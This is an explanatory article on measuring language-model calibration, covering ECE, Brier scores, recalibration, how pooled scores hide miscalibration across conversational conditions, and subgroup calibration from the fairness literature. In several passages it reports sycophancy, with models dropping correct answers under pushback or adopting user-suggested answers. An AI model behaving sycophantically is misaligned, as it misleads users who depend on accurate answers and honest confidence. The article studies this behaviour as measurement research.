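# Calibration of language models under different conversational conditions, and why a single calibration number misleads

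## What calibration is and how it is measured in language models

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a predictor is and how often it is right. If a predictor gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence and about eighty are correct, it is calibrated at that level. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and researchers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Someone who asks a model about a drug dose needs to know how far to trust the reply, and a confidence figure helps only if it is well calibrated.

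*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the usual definition of calibration. If a forecaster is calibrated, then in the long run it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Testing this takes many forecasts, because a single 30% forecast is compatible with both rain and no rain. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviewed forecasting programmes in the United States and concluded that the human forecasters' probabilities were reliable, which is the meteorologists' word for calibrated.

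For a model that answers questions, the condition is

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a share p of the answers it gives with that confidence is correct. This share is measured over a particular population of questions, asked in a particular way, and the same model can get a different result if either changes.

### Where the confidence comes from

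Researchers obtain a language model's confidence in several ways, because the model has no single probability like the one a weather forecaster announces.

Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its own answer. Their product is the probability of the whole answer. Because this product becomes tiny for long answers, many researchers use the geometric mean instead. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 have a product of 0.65 and a geometric mean of 0.87. For multiple-choice questions, it is simpler to use the probability of the answer's letter, such as "B". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models were well calibrated by this measure, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. They expected problems without the list, because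 the probability of one answer is split among its paraphrases, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, for instance "I am 80% sure". Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, and it is the only one of these figures that an ordinary user sees.

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced a method called P(True). The model proposes an answer. The researcher then shows it the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability the model assigns to the token "True" as its confidence.

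The remaining approach is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples agree, the confidence is 0.7. The intuition, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) puts it, is that a confident model should give stable answers, though a model can also repeat the same mistake ten times. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines sampling with stated confidence. It takes the majority answer from four samples and averages the confidence stated in the samples that gave it.

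These numbers can differ for the same answer. A model might give "Canberra" a token probability of 0.97, state 90% confidence when asked, assign 0.75 to "True", and produce "Canberra" in only six of ten samples. Each calibration score applies to only one of these signals, so a paper that doesn't name the signal reports an incomplete result.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

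Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers can't check the formal condition for calibration separately at each confidence value. The standard method is to group answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are correct.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Its confidences, in ascending order, are 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95. The answers at 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.85 are wrong and the other six are right. Three bins give this:

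| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's mean confidence, which here gives the points (0.50, 0), (0.70, 0.75) and (0.90, 0.75). With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, as in the lowest and highest bins, and points above it indicate underconfidence, as in the middle bin.

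Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. For the ten answers that is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.18. Papers often write it as 18%.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made expected calibration error (ECE), then two years old, a standard measure for neural networks. It also found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated, which surprised people at the time. On one set of labelled photographs, a small network of 1990s design had an ECE of 4.9%, while a modern one with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.5%, mostly from overconfidence.

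ECE depends on the bins. Merge the lower two bins in the table and the result drops from 0.18 to 0.14, although no answer and no confidence has changed. The drop comes from cancellation: the middle bin was slightly underconfident and the bottom one badly overconfident, and the merged bin nets one against the other. Guo and colleagues used fifteen bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues used ten with equal numbers of answers, so an ECE from one paper isn't strictly comparable with an ECE from the other. (Ten answers are also far too few for a real measurement. With two answers in a bin, the share correct can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.)

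The choice of confidence signal matters at least as much. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering trivia questions had an ECE of 6% using token probabilities, 20% using agreement among samples, 22% using verbalized confidence and 23% using P(True).

### Calibrated and useless

The model in the example got six answers out of ten right. Suppose a second model gets the same six right but states 60% confidence every time. All its answers fall in one bin, where the mean confidence and the share correct are both 0.60, so its ECE is zero. Yet its confidence scores can't help anyone tell the four wrong answers from the six right ones. In *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, DeGroot (1987) compared two well-calibrated weather forecasters: a "useless forecaster",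 who always gives the same probability, as the second model does, and a perfect forecaster, who says only 0% or 100% and is always right.

The second model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model's six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 21 of them, for an AUROC of 0.875. The second model gives every answer 60% confidence, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as coin flipping. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so subtracting 0.3 from all of the first model's confidences would change its calibration substantially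 but leave its AUROC the same.

Some language models behave much like the constant forecaster, but without its good calibration. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

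Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Lower is better. The first model scores 0.19 and the constant one 0.24, so the Brier score puts the two in the opposite order from ECE, and most users would agree with the Brier score. It is also harder to game. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out, a model can push its ECE toward zero by always quoting the average accuracy of the dataset, while the Brier score reaches its minimum only when the confidences match the true frequencies.

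The price is that a Brier score on its own doesn't reveal what went wrong. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, show this with weather that alternates strictly between rain and sun. The Brier score splits exactly into a calibration part (how far each forecast value lies from the frequency of rain on the days that got it) and a refinement part (how mixed the days within each forecast value are):

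| Forecast on rainy / dry days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The last forecaster sorts the days perfectly but assigns them the wrong probabilities, which we can correct by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. No such relabeling would improve the middle forecaster's predictions. So when a model's Brier score gets worse in some kind of conversation, the cause may be worse calibration, worse discrimination, or both.

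A model's calibration score can also change when only its accuracy changes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence q and is right with frequency a. Its ECE is |a − q| and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). If q stays at 0.9 while accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the ECE triples from 0.1 to 0.3 and the Brier score rises from 0.17 to 0.33. Yang and colleagues were concerned with comparisons between different models, and in their data a larger accuracy advantage tended to accompany a larger advantage in ECE (a correlation of −0.67 over 40 comparisons, negative because a lower ECE is better). The same arithmetic applies to one model in two conversations. If a user talks a model out of correct answers, its ECE can rise without any change in its confidence, so accuracy and mean confidence have to be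 examined separately to see which changed.

### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects a model's confidences after training when they are consistently off. It fits a function from raw confidence to observed accuracy on questions with known answers, then applies that function to the model's later confidences. Much recalibration in practice uses one of two simple methods.

Temperature scaling divides a network's logits, the raw scores it turns into probabilities, by a single number T, the temperature. With two options scored 2 and 0, the top option gets a probability of 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2, so a temperature above 1 reduces an overconfident model's confidence. The scaling doesn't change which option scores highest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. Guo and colleagues chose T to fit a held-out set of examples, and this one parameter reduced the 110-layer network's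 ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Platt scaling fits a straight line in log-odds:

log(p̂ / (1 − p̂)) = αz + β

Here z is any raw score that goes up with confidence, p̂ is the corrected probability, and α and β are fitted to data. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) notes that fewer than a hundred examples can be enough to fit them. Since z can come from a stated percentage, the method also works on verbalized confidence. If z is the log-odds of the stated figure, α is 0.5 and β is 0, a stated 90% (odds of nine to one) becomes 75% (three to one). If a model states 99% for every answer, the corrected probabilities will also all be equal. As long as α is positive, Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination.

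Both methods rely on the assumption, stated by Guo and colleagues, that the examples used for fitting and the cases met later come from the same distribution. Dawid had already noted the difficulty in 1982, writing that a forecaster who recalibrates may get a satisfactory curve overall, but forecasts and frequencies might not match on a chosen subset of the days. Computer scientists working on fairness later developed a theory for subsets of people, with a stricter standard called multicalibration.

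For a language model, the subsets can be kinds of conversation. Zhang and colleagues observe that earlier work on calibration mostly looked at single questions with single answers. A typical study also puts every question in the same prompt format. Real users argue, hint at the answer they would like, compliment the model, or mention that something important depends on the reply. Models are also known to be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. An ECE of 5% on a list of plain questions therefore may not reflect how well calibrated the model is in these other conversations.

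## Mathematical results: what an average over conditions hides

A test set that mixed plain questions with arguments, hints and compliments would be closer to real use. But one pooled number still wouldn't show how well calibrated a model is in each kind of conversation, because overconfidence in one kind cancels underconfidence in another.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all with 80% confidence. Half are answers to plain questions, and 90% of those are correct. The other half come after pushback, a user message that doubts or contradicts the model's first answer, and 70% of those are correct. In total, 800 of the 1,000 answers are correct, so the pooled ECE is 0. Within each condition it is 0.10, because the model is underconfident on plain questions and overconfident after pushback. A user who relies on the stated confidence after pushback would expect 20% of the answers to be wrong,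 but 30% are.

The pooled ECE also depends on the mix of questions. If 90% of the questions are plain, overall accuracy is 0.88 and the pooled ECE is 0.08, from underconfidence. If only 10% are plain, accuracy is 0.72 and the ECE is again 0.08, this time from overconfidence. With a share w of plain questions, the pooled ECE is |0.1 − 0.2w|, which ranges from 0 to 0.10. Two laboratories testing the same model on different mixes could therefore disagree about whether it should raise or lower its confidence.

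### How much pooling can hide

Pooling can make a model look better calibrated than it is on average within its conditions, but never worse, as long as the bins stay the same. To see why, let n(k, j) be the number of answers in confidence bin k under condition j, and let d(k, j) be the share of them that are correct minus their mean confidence. The pooled gap in bin k is the average of the d(k, j) weighted by the n(k, j), so

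pooled ECE = (1/N) Σₖ |Σⱼ n(k, j) d(k, j)|

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values (the triangle inequality), which gives

pooled ECE ≤ (1/N) Σₖ Σⱼ n(k, j) |d(k, j)| = Σⱼ (Nⱼ / N) × ECEⱼ

where Nⱼ is the number of answers in condition j and ECEⱼ is the ECE of those answers alone. The right-hand side is the size-weighted average of the ECEs within conditions, 0.10 in the example. The two sides are equal only if, in every bin, no condition is overconfident while another is underconfident.

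Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give the same bound in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and warn that it fails for an unweighted average. If 900 answers in one condition have a gap of 0.10 and 100 answers in another have none, the pooled ECE is 0.09 but the simple average of the two conditions is 0.05. The bound can also fail if a researcher draws new bins for each condition, because errors that the pooled bins kept apart may cancel out in a wide bin.

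Kelly and Smyth (2022), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy at each value of a variable, such as a patient's age, and averaged these gaps. They proved that this average can be 0.25 for a classifier with two options even when its ECE is 0, and that the figure approaches 0.5 as the number of options grows. For example, the average is 0.25 if a model always states 75% confidence but is always right in one half of the cases and right half the time in the other.

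Kelly and Smyth also showed that the two measures agree when a model is always overconfident or always underconfident. The pooled number is therefore most misleading after recalibration, because recalibration brings the average gap close to zero and any large gaps that remain must mostly have opposite signs. Their model for predicting heart disease had an ECE of 0.74% after Platt scaling, but it was underconfident by about five percentage points for younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones.

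Lin and colleagues found a larger cancellation in a language model agent that looked things up over several steps before answering. At each step of 300 tasks, the model stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. At the first step, it stated 49% on average, and 66% of the runs succeeded. At the sixth step, which only 15 runs reached, it stated 45% on average, and 13% of those runs succeeded. The pooled ECE was 0.125. Fitting one recalibration curve to all steps cut this to 0.028 but raised the overconfidence at the sixth step from 0.32 to 0.41.

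Pooled calibration does carry over to every condition if, for someone who already knows the confidence, the condition adds no information about correctness:

P(correct | confidence = p, condition = j) = P(correct | confidence = p)

If the model is calibrated overall, the right-hand side is p, so the left-hand side is p too. Accuracy can still fall after pushback, as long as confidence falls with it, so that an answer at 80% has the same chance of being right whatever came before. The example violates the equality because an 80% answer's chance of being right depends on whether the user had objected. Exact equality is hard to achieve across many overlapping conditions, and multicalibration requires only approximate equality within each chosen group.

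### Grouping loss

A calibration curve averages over much more than the kind of conversation. Answers with the same confidence may differ in topic, difficulty or wording, and so in their true chance of being correct. The resulting error is called grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates it with a classifier that assigns some patients a 60% risk of cancer. The classifier is calibrated because 60% of them do have cancer, but the patients could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has the disease and another in which only 20% do.

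The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier = average of (s − c)² + average of (c − q)² + average of q(1 − q)

Here s is the confidence of an answer, c is the average accuracy at that confidence, and q is the answer's own chance of being correct. The first term is the calibration loss and the second the grouping loss. The last is irreducible, since even someone who knew q exactly couldn't predict the outcome for certain. (The refinement part described earlier is the grouping loss and the irreducible loss together.) If all answers within a condition have the same chance of being correct, the three mixes of the example come out like this:

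| Plain / pushback | Pooled ECE | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 0.0036 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| 10% / 90% | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 0.0036 | 0.198 | 0.208 |

Calibration loss and grouping loss add up to 0.01 in every row, because the stated 80% is always 0.1 away from the true chance. Changing the mix only moves error between calibration loss, which a calibration curve shows, and grouping loss, which it doesn't.

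Nobody can observe the true chance that a single answer is correct, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the answers at each confidence level into groups and compare the groups' accuracies. This gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, because the comparison misses differences inside a group. Suppose half of the pushback in the example is polite, with 80% of the answers correct, and half is angry, with 60% correct. The grouping loss in the evenly mixed case is then 0.015, but a researcher who separates only plain questions from pushback would measure only 0.010.

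Recalibration with a single curve can't remove this error, because it gives every answer at 80% confidence the same new value. Perez-Lebel and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier until its overall curve was good, but it was still strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. They also tested a language model that sorted questions by topic, and found grouping loss on five topics absent from its training but no evidence of it on the five it had trained on. Sorting questions is very different from conversation, but the result is a reason to look for hidden errors where a conversation differs from the calibration data.

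Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, looked for the same thing in chat-tuned models. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how often repeated samples agreed. The overall calibration curve lay close to the diagonal, but calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Their lower-bound estimate of the grouping loss on birth dates was only 0.002, compared with a Brier score of 0.114. Grouping loss is also an average, so it can be small even when errors are severe for a minority.

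### Three questions about a change of condition

When the conversational condition changes, a researcher can ask whether the model's confidence also changes, whether it still matches accuracy, and whether it changes as much as a rational reasoner's would. Studies often treat these as one question, although the answers can differ.

The model in the example states 80% confidence before and after pushback, and its ECE is 0.10 in both conditions. A second model gets the same answers right but states 90% on plain questions and 70% after pushback. Its ECE is 0 in both conditions, even though its confidence drops by 20 points. Whether confidence should drop or stay steady after pushback therefore depends on what happens to accuracy.

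How far a rational reasoner's confidence should move depends on how much evidence the pushback provides. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, made this measurable by telling a model how reliable its critic was. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then read that another language model with a stated accuracy had picked the other one. If p is the model's confidence in its first choice and r is the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives the new confidence in that choice:

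p′ = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

This assumes that the adviser is equally reliable whether the model is right or wrong. A model that is 80% confident in its answer should drop to 63% when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. If the adviser is no better than a coin flip, the model should stay at 80%. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the model should drop to 31% and switch to the other option.

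A model can follow this rule perfectly and still fail a calibration test. The researchers presented opposing advice from a fictional adviser on every question, whether the model's first choice was right or wrong, so the advice contained no information about the truth. A model that believed the prompt would lower its confidence from 80% to 63% in choices that were still right 80% of the time, making it underconfident by 17 points when measured against accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the model's confidence with the Bayesian result instead of with accuracy. The same mismatch arises in any experiment that contradicts every answer, whereas real users presumably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones.

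Real users also have no stated accuracy, so *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) takes all the inputs to Bayes' rule from the model itself. The model estimates how likely a claim is, how likely some piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and how likely the claim is given the evidence. *BASIL* then compares the last estimate with the one that the others imply. This doesn't require a correct answer, so the method works even for moral judgments, but it tests only consistency, and a model with absurd starting beliefs can pass. Sycophancy can also improve a model's score. If a model normally reacts too little to evidence, a push toward the user's view may bring its estimate closer to the Bayesian figure, which Atwell and colleagues describe as being right for the wrong reason.

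Whether a change of mind was justified is also a separate question from whether it led to a correct answer, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes true. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) therefore argues for judging the change by the support available at the time. Its experiments also show why stability alone is a poor goal. Claude Opus 5 adopted answers that a user suggested 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Opus's rate rose only to 27%, while Sonnet's rose to 98%. Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct.

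### Measures for separate conditions

Most of the experiments on conversational conditions use one or more of these measures, shown here with their values in the example:

| Measure | Definition | Plain questions and pushback |
|---|---|---|
| ECE per condition | ECE of the answers from one condition | 0.10 and 0.10 |
| ECE at turn T | ECE of the model's T-th reply in each conversation | 0.10 at turn 2, if pushback follows the first reply |
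| Worst-condition ECE | The largest ECE of any condition | 0.10 |
| Signed gap | Mean confidence minus share correct; positive means overconfident | −0.10 and +0.10 |
| Change in Brier score | Brier score without a feature minus Brier score with it; positive means better with it | 0.10 − 0.22 = −0.12 |

Zhang and colleagues introduced ECE@T, the ECE at a given turn, alongside a version pooled over all turns. On trivia questions, the ECE of their Llama model's token probabilities was 6% for first replies and 26% for second replies, which came after persuasive messages, but the pooled figure was 9%.

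Sicilia and colleagues used the change in Brier score to compare answers with and without a user's suggestion, but a change in Brier score doesn't always mean a change in calibration. In the example, the Brier score gets worse by 0.12 after pushback even though the ECE is the same in both conditions. The whole change comes from the irreducible part, because outcomes are harder to predict at 70% accuracy than at 90%. Sicilia and colleagues also report a Brier skill score, which corrects for this difference in difficulty by dividing the Brier score by a(1 − a), where a is the average accuracy, and subtracting the result from 1. In the example, the skill score is −0.11 for plain questions and −0.05 after pushback, so on this measure the model does slightly better after pushback. Both values are negative because always giving the condition's average accuracy as the confidence would produce a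 better Brier score than the model's.

Unlike ECE, the signed gap shows the direction of an error. But positive and negative errors can cancel within a condition, for instance if low confidences are too low and high ones too high, so the signed gap should be reported alongside ECE rather than in place of it. Kumaran and colleagues report a similar signed score that compares confidence with the Bayesian result instead of accuracy. A score of zero means that the model updated correctly given the information in the prompt, but its confidence may still be far from calibrated, as with the imaginary adviser.

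### Could the differences be noise?

Splitting a dataset by condition leaves fewer answers in each part, and ECE is biased upward when there are few answers. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance deviations count as error whichever way they go. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 50 answers at 80% confidence should get 40 right, but 37 or 43 would be unremarkable, and the expected gap is about 0.045. For n answers at confidence p, it is roughly

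0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 answers this comes to 0.014, so the gaps of 0.10 in the example are far too large to be noise. But the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model depends on the number of answers per bin. If the same 500 answers were spread over ten bins of 50, all at confidences near 80%, it would go back up to about 0.045.

Comparing many conditions makes this worse. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, 50 in each of 20 conditions. The pooled ECE will be about 0.01, the average ECE within conditions about 0.045, and the worst of the 20 about 0.12. Someone who saw only the pooled and worst values might wrongly conclude that pooling had hidden a serious failure. The inequality above holds in every sample as well as in theory, so with the same bins, the weighted average of the ECEs within conditions can't be lower than the pooled ECE.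 Finding that it is higher is therefore not, by itself, evidence that pooling hid miscalibration.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured the bias by simulating models whose true calibration error was known, and found it was most severe for perfectly calibrated models. A small experiment in *The Confidence Trap* (2026) fits that pattern, finding only a modest bias in a badly calibrated language model. The average ECE was 0.263 in samples of 50 questions and 0.240 in samples of 500. The standard deviation between samples fell proportionally much more, from 0.038 to 0.008, partly because the samples of 500 came from a pool of only 771 questions and overlapped heavily. The bias is therefore most troublesome when comparing a condition in which the model is well calibrated with one in which it may not be, which is the comparison that matters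 here.

Lin and colleagues tested the objection on their agent data by simulating a forecaster that was perfectly calibrated at every step, with the same number of answers and the same bins as the real model. The simulated forecaster's worst-step ECE was typically 2.2 times its pooled ECE. The real model's ratio was 2.3, so that comparison gave no evidence of a problem at particular steps. The signed gap did provide evidence, since it was 0.38 higher late in the task than early on, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.51. The signed gap takes no absolute value, so chance deviations in opposite directions average out. It therefore doesn't have this upward bias and needs fewer answers.

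Researchers commonly use the bootstrap to estimate how much of a difference between conditions might be due to chance. They draw a new sample of the same size from their data, with replacement, so that some questions appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the difference on that sample, repeat both steps a thousand times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the range excludes zero, chance in the choice of questions is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

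The comparison is more precise if both conditions use the same questions and each resample keeps or drops a question's two answers together. Otherwise one condition may happen to get the harder questions. Suppose the 500 plain answers and the 500 answers after pushback come from the same 500 questions, and pushback turns 100 right answers into wrong ones and corrects none. The 95% interval for the 20-point fall in accuracy is then about ±3.5 points, compared with ±4.8 points for two separate sets of questions.

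Even with paired data, a sample of a few hundred questions may be enough to show a difference in mean confidence but not in ECE. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) compared two ways of calculating confidence on the same questions, for 15 combinations of model and dataset. The difference in mean confidence was clear in all 15, but the difference in ECE was clear in only 11. The other four came from a sample of 466 questions.

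When a conversation contributes several answers, the bootstrap should resample whole conversations, because answers from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. The bootstrap doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE, since each resample has its own chance deviations. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers and, for nearly calibrated models, an estimator that subtracts the error expected from chance. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) builds intervals around an estimator of this kind, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps.

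None of these methods accounts for the choice of prompts. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that its bootstrap intervals measure the variation to expect given the material used, not what would happen with other models, datasets or ways of asking for confidence. Sending "Are you sure?" after 10,000 answers can measure the effect of that question very precisely but give little idea of what "I think that's wrong" would do.

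## Subgroup calibration in the fairness literature

The demand for calibration within each group, not only on average, came from the use of scores to make decisions about people. It has long been a standard in educational and psychological testing, where a test that meets it counts as free from predictive bias. It became publicly controversial in 2016 because of COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending.

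The news organisation ProPublica analysed the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the scores were biased. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, and several academic critics replied that the scores had the same meaning for both races, since black and white defendants with similar scores reoffended at similar rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed data on 6,150 of these defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct.

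Without calibration within groups, a score of 7 might mean a 60% risk for one race and a 45% risk for another, and a judge who wanted an accurate estimate would have to take the defendant's race into account when reading the score. Equal error rates are also desirable, because people who will not reoffend should have the same chance of a high score whatever group they belong to. Two proofs from 2016 and 2017 established that a risk score can't generally have both properties.

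### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and that 50 people in group A and 30 in group B will reoffend. A tool gives everyone a risk of either 70% or 20%, and it is calibrated in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 70%: reoffend / don't | 42 / 18 | 14 / 6 |
| Rated 20%: reoffend / don't | 8 / 32 | 16 / 64 |
| Non-reoffenders rated 70% | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
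| Reoffenders rated 20% | 8 of 50 (16%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

A 70% rating is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get that rating in group A as in the other group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no cleverer tool would avoid this. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who reoffend. In group A, for instance, 60 people at 70% and 40 people at 20% add up to 50. Now let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Then

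Group A: 50x + 50y = 50

Group B: 70x + 30y = 30

The first equation gives y = 1 − x, and substituting that into the second gives 40x = 0. So x is 0 and y is 1, meaning the tool predicts perfectly who will reoffend. The equations have other solutions only if the groups have the same base rate (the share of people who reoffend), because the two equations are then identical. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a tool that nearly meets all three conditions needs nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to human judges too.

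Chouldechova proved a similar result for tools that sort people into high and low risk. The false positive rate (FPR, the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk) depends on the base rate p, the share of high-risk people who do reoffend (PPV, for positive predictive value) and the false negative rate (FNR, the share of reoffenders rated low risk):

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

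If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and the false negative rate are the same for both groups, the formula gives black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. ProPublica's finding was therefore largely a consequence of the equal PPV that Northpointe cited in its defence.

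The theorems don't show which property to give up. One argument for keeping calibration uses weather forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain every day and another city a 20% chance, and it then rains on eight days out of ten in the first and two out of ten in the second. The forecasts were excellent, but the first city's dry days had a forecast of 80%, compared with 20% for the second city's. The first city's mayor might complain that the forecasts kept tourists away, but no forecaster could have provided what the mayor wanted, because nobody could have told the dry days from the wet ones in advance.

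The same reasoning applies to a language model, with its accuracy in a condition as the base rate. In the example of plain questions and pushback, the model that always states 80% has equal error rates in the sense of Kleinberg and colleagues, although it is calibrated in neither condition. The model that states 90% on plain questions and 70% after pushback is calibrated in both, but it states higher confidence in its wrong answers on plain questions than after pushback. A difference between conditions in a model's average confidence in wrong answers is therefore not enough to show miscalibration.

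Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated tool can equalise one kind of error between two groups, or one weighted sum of the two kinds, but not more. They measure errors by average scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues do. To equalise the error, they randomly select members of the group with the lower error and replace their scores with the group's average. This keeps the scores calibrated but makes them less informative.

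In the table, non-reoffenders have an average score of 0.38 in group A and 0.24 in group B. If group A's average had been 0.27, replacing about half of group B's scores with 0.30 would have matched it. But replacing all of them only raises group B's average to 0.30, so the method fails here. It failed in the same way when Pleiss and colleagues tried it on COMPAS. On a dataset about incomes, they could equalise false negatives between women and men, but this widened the gap in false positives. They proved that no calibrated alternative has lower error, but were still unhappy with the method because it makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and ignores information about randomly chosen people.

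### Multicalibration

Predictions can be calibrated within each of two large groups and still be unfair. Suppose half the members of a poor community are certain to repay a loan and the other half are certain not to. A bank that gives every member a 50% chance of repaying is calibrated for the community, but it turns away reliable borrowers whom it might have identified from its own data. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap. If these include the reliable half of the community as well as the whole, the bank has to predict a repayment chance close to 100% for that half.

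For a language model, let cᵢ be the confidence in answer i and qᵢ the answer's own chance of being correct. The confidences are α-calibrated on a group S if

|average of (qᵢ − cᵢ) over the answers in S with confidence v| ≤ α, for every v

The definition exempts a share α of the answers in S, mainly because some confidence levels contain too few answers to check. The confidences are α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if they are α-calibrated on every group in it.

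Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition that drops the words "with confidence v", so it only limits the signed gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. Large errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel out. Suppose every answer in a group has a 50% chance of being correct, and the model states 100% confidence for half of them and 0% for the rest. The average confidence matches the average accuracy, although every stated confidence is off by 50 points.

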